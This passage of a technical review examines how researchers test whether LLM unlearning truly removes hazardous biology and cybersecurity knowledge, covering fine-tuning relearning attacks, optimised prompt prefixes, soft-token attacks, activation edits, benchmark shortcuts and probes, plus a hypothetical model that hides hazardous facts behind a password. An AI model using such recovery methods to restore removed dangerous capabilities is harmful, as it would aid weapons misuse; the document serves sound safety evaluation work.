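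The argument is sound for a single release if everyone else's releases are already fixed. It is weaker as a rule for the whole industry, because each developer's release becomes part of the next developer's baseline. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases could gradually reach High capability without any one of them making a clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk. A fixed upper limit would stop this accumulation, provided outsiders could see and check it. METR's review shows that they can't yet do so at OpenAI. Evaluators could also compare every new release with the models available on one fixed date, which would make the accumulated increase visible.

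The estimate of added danger also depends on which existing models go into the comparison. A closed model may be more capable than an open one, but its users can lose access. Anthropic says it banned accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Counting such a model's full capability as already available would make an open release look safer than it is. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what attackers could extract from a closed model, which is a reasonable test of capability, but ordinary users can't download such a version.

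Society can also limit the harm that a model adds without changing the model. RAND (2026) proposes nine layers of defence, including wider screening of orders for materials that could be used in a biological weapon. Such screening works whichever model an attacker used, so it offers some protection even if a developer underestimated Δ. But RAND expects some of the safeguards to take years to build, so a developer can't count on those when releasing a model today.

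The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, has a chapter on the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, and to at least match what realistic attackers could do. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless they search early and can't find any, or the model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. The second exception resembles marginal risk, but its baseline is stricter because the reference model's own risks have to be acceptable. A new model therefore doesn't qualify just by being no worse than whatever people can already download.

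## Does fine-tuning reveal old knowledge or teach it again?

An attacker may not care whether fine-tuning uncovers old knowledge or teaches it again, but the difference matters to anyone judging an unlearning method. If the model learned the answers from the fine-tuning, the method may have worked, and the evaluator has measured only what the fine-tuning taught.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that the usual tests can't distinguish knowledge the model still had from knowledge it was taught again. They call it information injection when an evaluation puts into the model the knowledge it is meant to detect. They see this in both fine-tuning and optimised prompts, including those Łucki and colleagues used. They argue that the published evidence of failure doesn't settle whether current unlearning works, and they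 don't claim that it does.

### Learning about authors who don't exist

A recovery test on retain-set text assumes that the text can't help a model answer questions about the forget set. Feng and colleagues checked this with TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They generated a multiple-choice version with 2,000 questions, ten per author. They used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model that came out before TOFU and so can't have been trained on it. They fine-tuned copies on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested them on held-out ones. Accuracy rose significantly, even though facts about one invented author shouldn't help with questions about another.

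They infer that TOFU contains spurious correlations, patterns that let a model pick right answers without knowing anything about the author in the question. For example, if right options tend to be longer than wrong ones, a model can learn this from any hundred questions and apply it to the rest.

Two simpler explanations may account for part of the gain. Phi-1.5 may have had little practice with multiple-choice questions, so the fine-tuning may have taught it the format. The training and test questions may also have covered the same authors. Feng and colleagues describe the questions as about distinct people but don't say they divided the set by author. If they divided it at random, the 500 training questions would cover about 94% of the authors, and learning one fact about a person can help the model with another.

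Whichever explanation is right, a model with no memory of the authors improved, so the same improvement in an unlearned model on TOFU is no evidence of hidden knowledge. The explanation does affect how far the problem extends to other tests. Patterns in the options and practice with the format could inflate recovery scores on WMDP too, but an evaluator can prevent overlap by splitting the questions carefully. Neither problem affects the RMU result from Łucki and colleagues very much, because they fine-tuned that model on plain biology text, which has no options to learn from.

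Feng and colleagues also found that relearning tends to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning text has the same format as the text used for unlearning. They unlearned one model with NPO on multiple-choice questions and another with RMU on full biology texts, then fine-tuned each on retain-set material in both formats. They treat the difference as a sign of injection, because an evaluator needs to know how the developer unlearned the model to choose the right format. But they also say the two formats can encode the same information, so the facts in the text can't easily explain the difference. The difference fits better with fine-tuning that reverses a particular change to the weights.

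### Whether a prompt can contain the answers

The prefix that raised Łucki and colleagues' RMU model to nearly 54% on WMDP-Bio was 100 tokens long. Feng and colleagues ask whether it could simply have contained the answers. Recording a choice among four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 holds log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits. They compare two quantities:

answers recovered: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

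room in the prompt: 100 tokens × 15 bits ≈ 1,500 bits

The prompt is just large enough, so they consider it unclear whether it reactivated old knowledge or supplied new knowledge.

The comparison understates how much room there was. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right with no information, and a message that may contain errors can be much shorter than a perfect one. By the standard formula for lossy compression, about 350 bits could in theory raise accuracy on WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions from 25% to 54%.

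But a prompt with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. It also compared the unlearned model's activations with the base model's, but it did not use the remaining 1,260 or so questions, so it had almost no way to put their answers into the prompt. Those answers much more likely came from the unlearned model.

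One loophole remains, because a few examples can be enough to identify a rule that applies to every question. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple mathematical model. If only one of m possible rules fits an example, seeing that example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule, even when the answer holds only a bit or two of information. For instance, a prefix that made the model prefer the longest option could raise its score without containing or uncovering any knowledge of biology. It would do the same for a model that had never learned biology, but Feng and colleagues didn't test such a model.

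They did try to show that a prompt can inject answers. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the WMDP-Bio test questions until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on that copy using seven of the questions. When they gave the prefix to the original model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers.

Feng and colleagues had already trained the model on the test answers, so the weights that guided this search contained them. The search by Łucki and colleagues didn't have that advantage. The gain may not even come from injection, because a model this small may answer multiple-choice questions badly even when it knows the material, and a good prefix could help. Fitting a second prefix on the original model would have tested this. If that prefix had also reached 53.8%, the leaked answers would have contributed nothing. The experiment is a good reason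 to distrust a prompt fitted on a contaminated model, but only weak evidence against one fitted on an unlearned model.

### Soft tokens can produce anything

A model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers before processing it. An attacker with access to the weights can adjust those numbers directly, creating a "soft token" that needn't correspond to any word. Earlier studies had used soft tokens to extract supposedly unlearned material.

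Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this approach on a Llama 2 and a Llama 3 model with TOFU. For each question, they searched for soft tokens that would make the model output the known answer, and doubled the number of tokens whenever the search failed. The table gives the average number needed.

| Version of the model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
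|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The team then searched for soft tokens that would produce strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised. One soft token produced 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400. Each character came from a set of 94, so 150 of them hold about 980 bits, roughly 65 times what an ordinary token holds.

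A search that starts from the right answer can extract that answer from any model, so its success is not evidence that the model remembered it. Chen and colleagues suggest that prompts made of ordinary tokens may be better suited to auditing because they are weaker. Their result doesn't undermine the prefix found by Łucki and colleagues, which used ordinary tokens and worked on questions that weren't used in the search.

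Feng and colleagues want evaluators to publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add. They also recommend measuring the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. On 100 WMDP-Bio questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the base version of Zephyr-7B and 1.25 for the RMU version. Even after RMU, producing a typical right answer took fewer added tokens than the answer contained. This suggests that some knowledge survived, but the question itself also helps a model guess. Evaluators can't tell how much of the 1.25 reflects memory without the ratio for a model that was never exposed to the material.

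### Testing facts that the fine-tuning can't teach

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a fine-tuning test to avoid injecting the answers it tests for. They apply unlearning to a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, then randomly split the facts into two groups, T and V. They fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. Training on T may undo whatever stops the model from answering, but it can't supply the answers to V, so if accuracy on V returns, those answers were still in the weights.

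The test rests on a strict definition of removal:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer to a question, θ is the original model's weights, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, which is 0 when the unlearned weights contain no information about the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that date, the weights should be the same as they would have been if the year had been 1949, apart from the randomness of training.

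Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama-3-8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They tried RMU, gradient difference (called GradDiff in Che and colleagues' comparison), and a method that trains the model on random incorrect answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text, then fine-tuned and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. The table shows the share of accuracy on V that fine-tuning recovered when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

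| Facts | How the model learned them | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | Original training | At least 88% |
| MMLU questions, with different subjects in T and V | Original training | At least 88% |
| WMDP questions in biology and cybersecurity, without near-duplicates or skill-based questions | Original training | At least 88% |
| Random birth years for random names | Fine-tuning | High after RMU, under 35% after the other two methods |

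These percentages look somewhat higher than the residual fraction R would, because they don't correct for guessing. Each is a share of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If that accuracy were 60%, a figure of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 52.8%, which gives an R of 79%. The results also include some luck, because Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, tested each model after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best result on V. But most of the knowledge clearly came back. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent this. On the dataset of years, RMU left much of the knowledge recoverable even at a strength that cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

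The birthdays are the cleanest test because a program generated them at random. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a version of the model that had not previously been trained on them, and it scored at most 31.2% on V, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuning therefore taught almost nothing about V, so the high recovery after RMU must have come from birthdays still in the weights.

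The other two methods may have removed most of the birthdays. Their recovery rates were under 35%, which means that accuracy on V stayed below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned through fine-tuning are shallower and easier to remove. If so, tests on TOFU, which also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from the original training. A critic could instead point out that recovery stayed low for two of the three methods on the only dataset whose facts certainly can't be inferred from one another.

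In an earlier version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared twice with different years, and the test seemed to recover the birthdays. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. The corrected results contradict Roger's blog post about the paper, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, which still says that no technique came close to halving accuracy on any of the four datasets.

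They also checked that the test can find knowledge that is definitely there. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the weights that had stored the facts stayed the same. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on T brought it back to 83%. The unlearned model still scored 82% on birthdays it was meant to keep, so it had not blocked every question about birthdays.

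### Whether the TOFU result undermines this design

Phi-1.5 improved on questions about authors it had not been trained on, so a model might also improve on V without knowing any of the facts. For the birthdays, results from the never-exposed model suggest that this gain could be about 6 points. No such comparison exists for the other three datasets, because Llama 3's original training already included much of that material. In all three, patterns in the questions could carry over from T to V. For example, if the wrong options in the questions about years usually fell on both sides of the right one, a model could learn to choose a middle value.

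But such patterns could explain the 88% only if they raised a model with no knowledge of the facts nearly to the base model's score on all three differently constructed datasets. Feng and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger but didn't test their design, and nothing in the TOFU experiment suggests an effect that large. The 88% may be a few points too high, but most of the recovery is very hard to explain as new learning. An evaluator could make the missing comparison for biology by fine-tuning one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* on the T questions from WMDP and measuring how much its score on V rose.

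Other teams have adopted the approach. The MCU results described earlier come from this test. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) ran a similar test on another unlearning method, JensUn. It gave the attacker part of the forget set, and the attack recovered little of the rest.

A low score on V is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high score is that it remains. Deeb and Roger point out that recovering T may not bring back V if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model. In a discussion under his post, Roger describes a worse case, in which a model resists fine-tuning and reveals hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password. The test would detect none of these facts, even though they were all still in the weights.

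One commenter there objected that removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a gap whose shape would let the model work out the rest after training on a little related text. The test would then indicate hidden knowledge in a model that had none. Roger replied that an attacker might be able to use such a gap too. The definition of removal supports him, because if the shape of the gap determines which answers come back, the weights still depend on those answers and the information is still there.

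### Measuring how quickly a model improves

Some dangerous capabilities are skills rather than collections of facts. Practice at troubleshooting one experiment helps with the next, so an evaluator can't divide a skill into independent parts. Deeb and Roger accept that their test doesn't cover this. Donoway and colleagues, who include Roger, propose measuring how much information the model has to absorb from the training examples as it improves. They call this excess description length:

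EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

Here n is the number of examples, ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. EDL is the extra loss, in bits, from predicting the examples while the model was still learning.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, at a loss of 2 bits each, and both reach a loss of 0.5 bits after 100 examples. Model A reaches that loss after five examples, so its EDL is (5 × 2 + 95 × 0.5) − 100 × 0.5 = 7.5 bits. Model B improves steadily, with an average loss of 1.25 bits over the 100 examples, so its EDL is 125 − 50 = 75 bits. Testing the models only before and after training would show no difference between them. But model A absorbed a tenth as much information, which is what an evaluator would expect if the examples mainly showed it how to use something it already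 knew.

When the training answers are random, EDL is close to zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new questions. The same is true of the random birthdays for a model that has never seen them. Donoway and colleagues also expect that, as data is added, EDL per example will fall steadily if the model already has the skill and rise for a while if it doesn't. Learning the answer format can obscure this pattern early in training, so they recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself.

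They report that experiments on arithmetic and reasoning support these predictions. In one case, first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation cut the information it later needed by a factor of 10 to 100. These experiments don't involve unlearned models, for which EDL may be less reliable because it depends on how the evaluator trains the model. A defence such as TAR that disrupts fine-tuning could make old knowledge look new.

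### Controls that separate the two explanations

The most informative control is to apply the same fine-tuning to a reference model that was never exposed to the dangerous material. This model's gain includes everything learned from the fine-tuning itself, whether from facts in the text, patterns in the questions or practice with the format. If the unlearned model gains more, none of these can explain the difference.

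As a control, *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes image classifiers retrained without one class of images, which at first never identify that class correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one relearning test raised their accuracy on the missing class from 0% to about 66%, while another raised it to only about 12%. Without this control, an evaluator using the more powerful test would mistake such a gain for memory of images the model had never seen.

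The same control can also provide evidence that fine-tuning reveals old knowledge. In *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, every unlearned model trained on celebrity faces recovered more of the forgotten class than a retrained model did. That result comes from one run per model. The study has no such comparison for the much larger ImageNet collection because retraining would have cost too much.

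Fine-tuning the base model in the same way costs much less. If its score barely changes, the fine-tuning adds little to what the model originally knew and doesn't make it much better at taking the test. New knowledge then can't explain a high recovered score, but reteaching still could, because text that repeats a lost fact can help the unlearned model without helping a base model that still knows it.

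Checking general ability helps evaluators avoid overestimating or underestimating what a model still knows. If unlearning has left a model writing gibberish, fine-tuning may raise its score partly by restoring its ability to answer any question. If its general scores rise along with its score on the forgotten material, the gain may reflect this repair. Fine-tuning can also break the model, so that it scores badly even though the knowledge is still there. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several optimisers, the rules that decide how training adjusts the weights. One destroyed the general ability of every model tested, and another recovered nothing from any of them, so neither could show whether unlearning had worked. An evaluator should therefore confirm that the test recovers knowledge from a model known to have it, as Deeb and Roger did.

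Finally, if evaluators test on facts that nobody can guess, the model can't have inferred the answers from the fine-tuning text. Evaluators can then include part of the forget set in that text. This may be necessary, because *Distance Is Not Enough* found that a model can seem robust when an attacker has only retain-set text, but return most of the forgotten content when the attacker also has forget-set text.

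Deeb and Roger had to teach their random facts by fine-tuning, which may have made the facts easier to remove. A developer training a new model could avoid this by adding invented facts to the original training data and holding out a similar group. After unlearning, the developer would fine-tune the model on some of the added facts, then test it on the rest and on the held-out group. Since these two test groups would differ only in whether the model had seen them, the developer could use the held-out group as a never-exposed control instead of training a second model.

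## Do multiple-choice scores measure a dangerous capability?

Most of the scores so far come from WMDP, where a model chooses among four options. An attacker doesn't have the options and needs the model to produce the answer, often as one step in a long task. Evaluators who agree on a model's WMDP score can therefore still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. They can also get different scores for the same model, because there are several ways to mark the questions.

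### How a forced choice becomes a score

Evaluators usually mark WMDP questions by the most probable letter, whatever the model would actually write next:

counted answer = the letter ℓ in {A, B, C, D} with the highest Pr(ℓ | question and options)

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1% to A, 3% to B, 2% to C and 1% to D, and the other 93% goes to tokens that would begin a refusal or gibberish. The rule counts B as the model's answer, although a user would rarely see it. If B is correct, the model gets the same credit as one that assigned 99% to B.

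*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states the usual assumption that a score near 25% indicates successful unlearning. *EvoMU* (2026) still uses a similar rule, measuring forgetting by the fall in accuracy.

The score can be too high, because a model can find the right letter by ruling out implausible options or by noticing that one option is longer than the rest. It can also be too low, if the model knows the answer but fails to connect it to a letter. Models with similar scores can differ in these ways. RMU and ELM left Zephyr-7B with about the same score, but Jang and colleagues found that 90% of the ELM model's answers were valid letters, more than twice the share for RMU.

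### Right answers without the question

WMDP-Bio questions contain clues to the answer that have little to do with biology. The longest option is correct in 42% of the questions, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). Options such as "All of the above" are usually correct, and Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, tended to choose them whatever the other options were. In the same study, the model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of those, it also chose the correct option in every order without seeing the question.

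O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so they made a harder set of questions for *Deep Ignorance*. They gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three models guessing independently would all be right on about 20. The researchers removed those 405 questions, leaving 868 in the harder set.

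They also made a version without options, keeping the 1,076 questions that still make sense that way. The model never sees the four answers together. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each one as a reply, and counts the most probable:

counted answer = the option a with the highest (1/|a|) · log Pr(a | question)

Dividing by the answer's length |a| keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they contain more words. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and R uses the unfiltered model's score as the base score. The last row comes from an earlier version of the paper by O'Brien and colleagues.

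| WMDP-Bio questions | Number | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 54% |
| Answerable from the options alone | 405 | 73.3 | 49.1 | 50% |
| Harder set | 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 53% |
| Without options | 1,076 | 36.3 | 24.4 | −5% |

Dropping the shortcut questions lowers both models' scores but hardly changes R. Removing the answer options lowers R to about zero. Each R in the last two rows has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference between them. One evaluator could therefore report that filtering left half of the capability while another reports that it left none.

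The harder set doesn't remove every shortcut. The published totals imply that the three larger models answered 27% to 34% of its 868 questions correctly when they saw only the answer options. The strongly filtered model scored 34.7% when it also saw the questions, which is close to the top of that range, so much of its remaining score could come from the options.

But a model can sometimes choose correctly from the options alone because it knows virology. In some questions, the right option is a true statement about a virus and the others are false. Filtering cut the score on the shortcut questions by 24 points, though it should not affect a habit of choosing the longest option. Those questions evidently test some biology, so evaluators who discard them lose some information about what the model knows.

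Filtering might have removed practice at multiple-choice tests along with the biology. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after screening out hazardous terms. Both gained about 2 points on the harder set, leaving the gap between them unchanged, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

A high score after unlearning may also reflect knowledge that nobody tried to remove. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget sets for distinctive words of seven or more characters from each right answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. The check is crude, because many matches were coincidences and the search probably missed some real ones by ignoring short terms. Still, it suggests that much of WMDP-Cyber lies outside the material that developers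 use for unlearning. A model never exposed to the forget set might answer those questions too, so a high score could mean that the forget set was too narrow rather than that the method failed.

### Whether recovery tests reward the same shortcuts

Surface clues are a particular problem for recovery tests, because fine-tuning may teach a model to exploit them. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to choose among answer options without seeing the questions. On held-out items, it scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score 10%.

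The fine-tuned model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of an older benchmark that other researchers had corrected to reduce such problems, compared with 87% on the original. GoldenSwag had looked better when models were only prompted, so the fine-tuned model used clues that prompted models had not. O'Brien and colleagues also used prompts to build their harder set, so a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions might use clues there too.

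There is little direct evidence that answer length inflates WMDP scores. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 WMDP-Cyber questions after a recovery test. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy had risen, and in one of the other seven. With so few questions, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 9% of the time. The researchers checked length only after a language model had reviewed the same questions and suggested that the right answers were more detailed.

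O'Brien and colleagues also found that disturbing the activations of their filtered models was surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores, but not scores on questions without answer options. They suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

A model that knew no biology would score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest option, which for Zephyr-7B gives an R of 53%. Łucki and colleagues recovered 62% accuracy from RMU, well above 46%. Their weaker results, such as the 47% accuracy they recovered from NPO after fine-tuning on five texts, are close enough to 46% that an evaluator should check them in another format.

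### When the model has to write the answer

Feng and colleagues ran this kind of check on the optimised prefix that Łucki and colleagues had developed. With the prefix, the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 53.9% when they scored the answer letters but 26.3% when it had to write its answer. The second figure was very little better than for written answers without the prefix, which is the relevant comparison. The 25% expected from guessing doesn't apply, because a model that writes freely has no letters to guess among.

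The results after fine-tuning similarly depended on the scoring method. The unlearned models tended to return to the base model's accuracy when scored by letter, but not when scored by the probability of each answer's text. The NPO models recovered least under the second method.

Relearning tends to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning text matches the format used in unlearning. An evaluator who uses a different format may therefore report that recovery takes many examples, while another who uses the matching format recovers the same model's capability with few.

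A change of format can even change which unlearning method looks better. Feng and colleagues took the first 100 questions from each part of WMDP and searched for short additions to the prompt that would make the base, RMU and NPO versions of Zephyr-7B answer correctly. They counted success in three ways:

- The right letter only had to beat the other three letters. Both unlearning methods reduced the success rate slightly.
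- The right letter had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. Both methods reduced the success rate a great deal.
- The model had to write the right answer. RMU reduced the success rate in biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the base model's.

They recommend that evaluators publish results for every format, and argue that a model has not unlearned something it can still produce in even one format.

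The results don't show why the prefix worked only for letters. It may have taught the model a test-taking trick, or it may have restored the model's ability to recognise right answers while its writing stayed broken. Reading the model's reasoning can help distinguish these explanations.

### Six unlearned models and school mathematics

In 2026, an independent researcher ran recovery tests on six public unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose base model scores 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. Two were made with ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, which are variants of RMU and NPO, and another with IDK-AP, which trains a model to say that it doesn't know. In one experiment, the researcher fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

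| Version | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | R after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 92% | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 68% | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 60% | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 50% | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 40% | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 32% | 47.3 | 41.1 |

The RMU model's recovery is hard to explain as new learning, because school mathematics can't teach virology and the model's general ability fell slightly. The recovery appears to conflict with *Beyond Forgetting*, which found that Wikipedia text didn't restore knowledge after similar unlearning. The amount of fine-tuning may explain the difference.

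The GradDiff model's MMLU score more than doubled, so its gain on WMDP-Bio may come from a recovery in general ability. The NPO and NPO-ILU models wrote incoherent text, so their multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of whether they could help anyone.

In a separate experiment without fine-tuning, the researcher removed a direction from the unlearned models' activations, as Łucki and colleagues had done with RMU. This raised RMU's score from 28.0% to 53.9% and ILU-RMU's from 34.3% to 57.9%. The researcher then had the models write out responses to questions whose answers had changed. The reasoning in these responses supported only 40% of the RMU model's newly correct answers and 47% of the ILU-RMU model's.

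These percentages come from the activation experiment, not from the recovery to 69.5% after fine-tuning on mathematics. The researcher ran a smaller check after that fine-tuning, without hiding which model wrote each response, and saw a similar pattern.

Some unsupported answers are expected. If a model scores 53.9% by answering what it knows and guessing the rest, it knows about 39% of the answers and guesses another 15% correctly, so 29% of its correct answers are lucky guesses, which R already subtracts.

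Unlearning had also damaged the models' reasoning before the recovery intervention. Among questions that the RMU model answered correctly both before and after the intervention, 37% of the responses were incoherent or contradicted the chosen answer, compared with 30% for ILU-RMU and about 7% for the base model. The RMU model's rate was also 37% among questions it answered correctly only after the intervention, so the intervention probably didn't cause the problem.

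A better sign of false recovery is a correct letter followed by text that doesn't support it. For RMU, this happened in 23% of the newly correct answers and in none that had been correct all along. But for ILU-RMU, it happened in 10% of both groups. The percentages suggest groups of about 30 responses, which would give the 40% a margin of error of around 18 points. The work was done by one person and wasn't peer reviewed. It is reasonable evidence that letter scores overstate how much usable explanation comes back, but it can't show by how much.

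### What the alternatives get wrong

Removing the options stops a model from comparing them, but scoring the probability of one fixed answer can miss a fact that the model knows and words differently. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU. After unlearning with NPO, the original sentence about which language an invented author writes in had a probability score of 0.06, compared with an average of 0.98 for the original model. The unlearned model still replied that she mainly writes in English. Li, Wang and colleagues think that making one sentence less probable moves the probability to its paraphrases.

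*RepSelect* (2026) measures the probability a model assigns to the right answer on a filtered set of WMDP questions, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. This score can detect partial knowledge, such as Pan and Wang found in their models' second choices, but it may still miss a paraphrase.

An evaluator can avoid both problems by letting the model write its own answer and having a person or another language model grade it, but the results then depend on the grader. Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of grading on hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the correct grades using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

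| How the answers were scored | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as grader, without the right answer | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as grader, with the right answer | 0.98 |
| A grader with 1.7 billion weights, with the right answer | 0.97 |

In most of the multiple-choice errors, the model got credit that its written answer didn't deserve. On two other benchmarks, recent grading models that were given the correct answer agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. A small model with the correct answer graded better than a large one without it.

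These benchmarks don't test hazardous knowledge, and mathematical answers are easier to match than biological ones. Each question also has to be specific enough to have one right answer. One WMDP-Bio question asks which animal the researchers used in "the study" of a kidney disease but doesn't specify which study, so even an expert couldn't answer it without the options.

Grading of unlearned models also has to account for gibberish. In an example from Li, Wang and colleagues, a model unlearned by gradient ascent kept repeating the word "always" and got perfect scores for forgetting on the standard TOFU metrics. The researchers therefore had their grader rate fluency separately from similarity to the original answer.

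Two graders can also disagree because one is more lenient. Leniency can raise the score of a model that knows nothing, which is the zero point of R. Suppose the base model scores 60% on written answers and the unlearned model scores 12%. If a model that knows nothing would score zero, R is 20%. If the grader accepts one wrong answer in ten, that model would score 10%, and R is only 4%. Evaluators should have the same grader score answers from the base model and, if possible, a never-exposed model, and report how often the grader agrees with experts.

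Questions about laboratory troubleshooting come closer to the help an attacker would want. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, while a real biological threat may also require reasoning about images and using tools. But on harder questions, a wrong answer may come from weak reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The small models in most unlearning studies might score near chance even before unlearning, which would leave no drop to measure. Experts may also disagree about what went wrong in an experiment. A faulty question can mislead everyone who uses it, as OpenAI found with the earlier version of ProtocolQA.

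Agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, test whether it can apply its knowledge. They also give it the most ways to fail for reasons unrelated to that knowledge. An unlearned model could fail because it managed its time badly, as gpt-oss did on OpenAI's simulated network, while still knowing everything about the attack. The trial with novices also suggests that success on a computer wouldn't guarantee success in a laboratory.

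Multiple-choice questions remain useful for detecting traces of knowledge that a damaged model can't express in writing. A model that picks the right options but can't write the answers may pose little risk for now if a company offers it only through an interface. A developer about to publish the weights, however, should expect someone to restore its ability to write the answers.

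## Can the inside of the model settle a disagreement?

An unlearned model may fail a test because the knowledge is gone, or because something stops the model from using it. Evaluators often can't tell which from its answers, and fine-tuning the model to find out may teach it the knowledge they are looking for. An evaluator with access to the weights can instead look inside the model. Researchers have tried reading answers from the activations, comparing activations before and after relearning, and measuring which subjects the unlearning disturbed. Most of these methods also need the base model, so an outsider testing a private model can't use them.

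### Reading answers from the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an evaluator trains on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. For a question with four options, it computes

score for option k = wₖ · h + bₖ

where h is the list of activations at one layer, and wₖ and bₖ are numbers fitted on questions with known answers. The probe chooses the option with the highest score. If it does well on new questions that the model fails, that layer holds information about the answers that doesn't reach the output. Evaluators have also applied probes to models trained on genomes.

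A probe may find information that the model never uses. Activations also reflect surface features of a question, such as the length of each option. Choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a probe that learned only this rule could score well above chance on a model that knew no biology. Training a second probe on a never-exposed reference model would reveal the problem, because that probe would score just as well.

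If a linear probe fails to find the knowledge, that is only weak evidence that unlearning removed it, because the probe detects only information that a weighted sum of the activations can recover at the layer being probed. Li and colleagues used probes and a prompt search to check RMU when they published it. But RMU scrambles the activations, so a probe can miss knowledge that returns once someone undoes the scrambling.

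### Clearing the noise that RMU adds

Evaluators get stronger evidence by changing the activations and checking whether the model then answers correctly, because the model itself has to use whatever knowledge is left. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) tested RMU this way and found that it works mostly by flooding the residual stream with "junk" when the text is hazardous. The residual stream is the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to.

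When they removed the junk, the model became mostly coherent again on hazardous topics and recovered a significant part of its knowledge, but not all. They conclude that RMU also has a deeper effect, which keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is removed.

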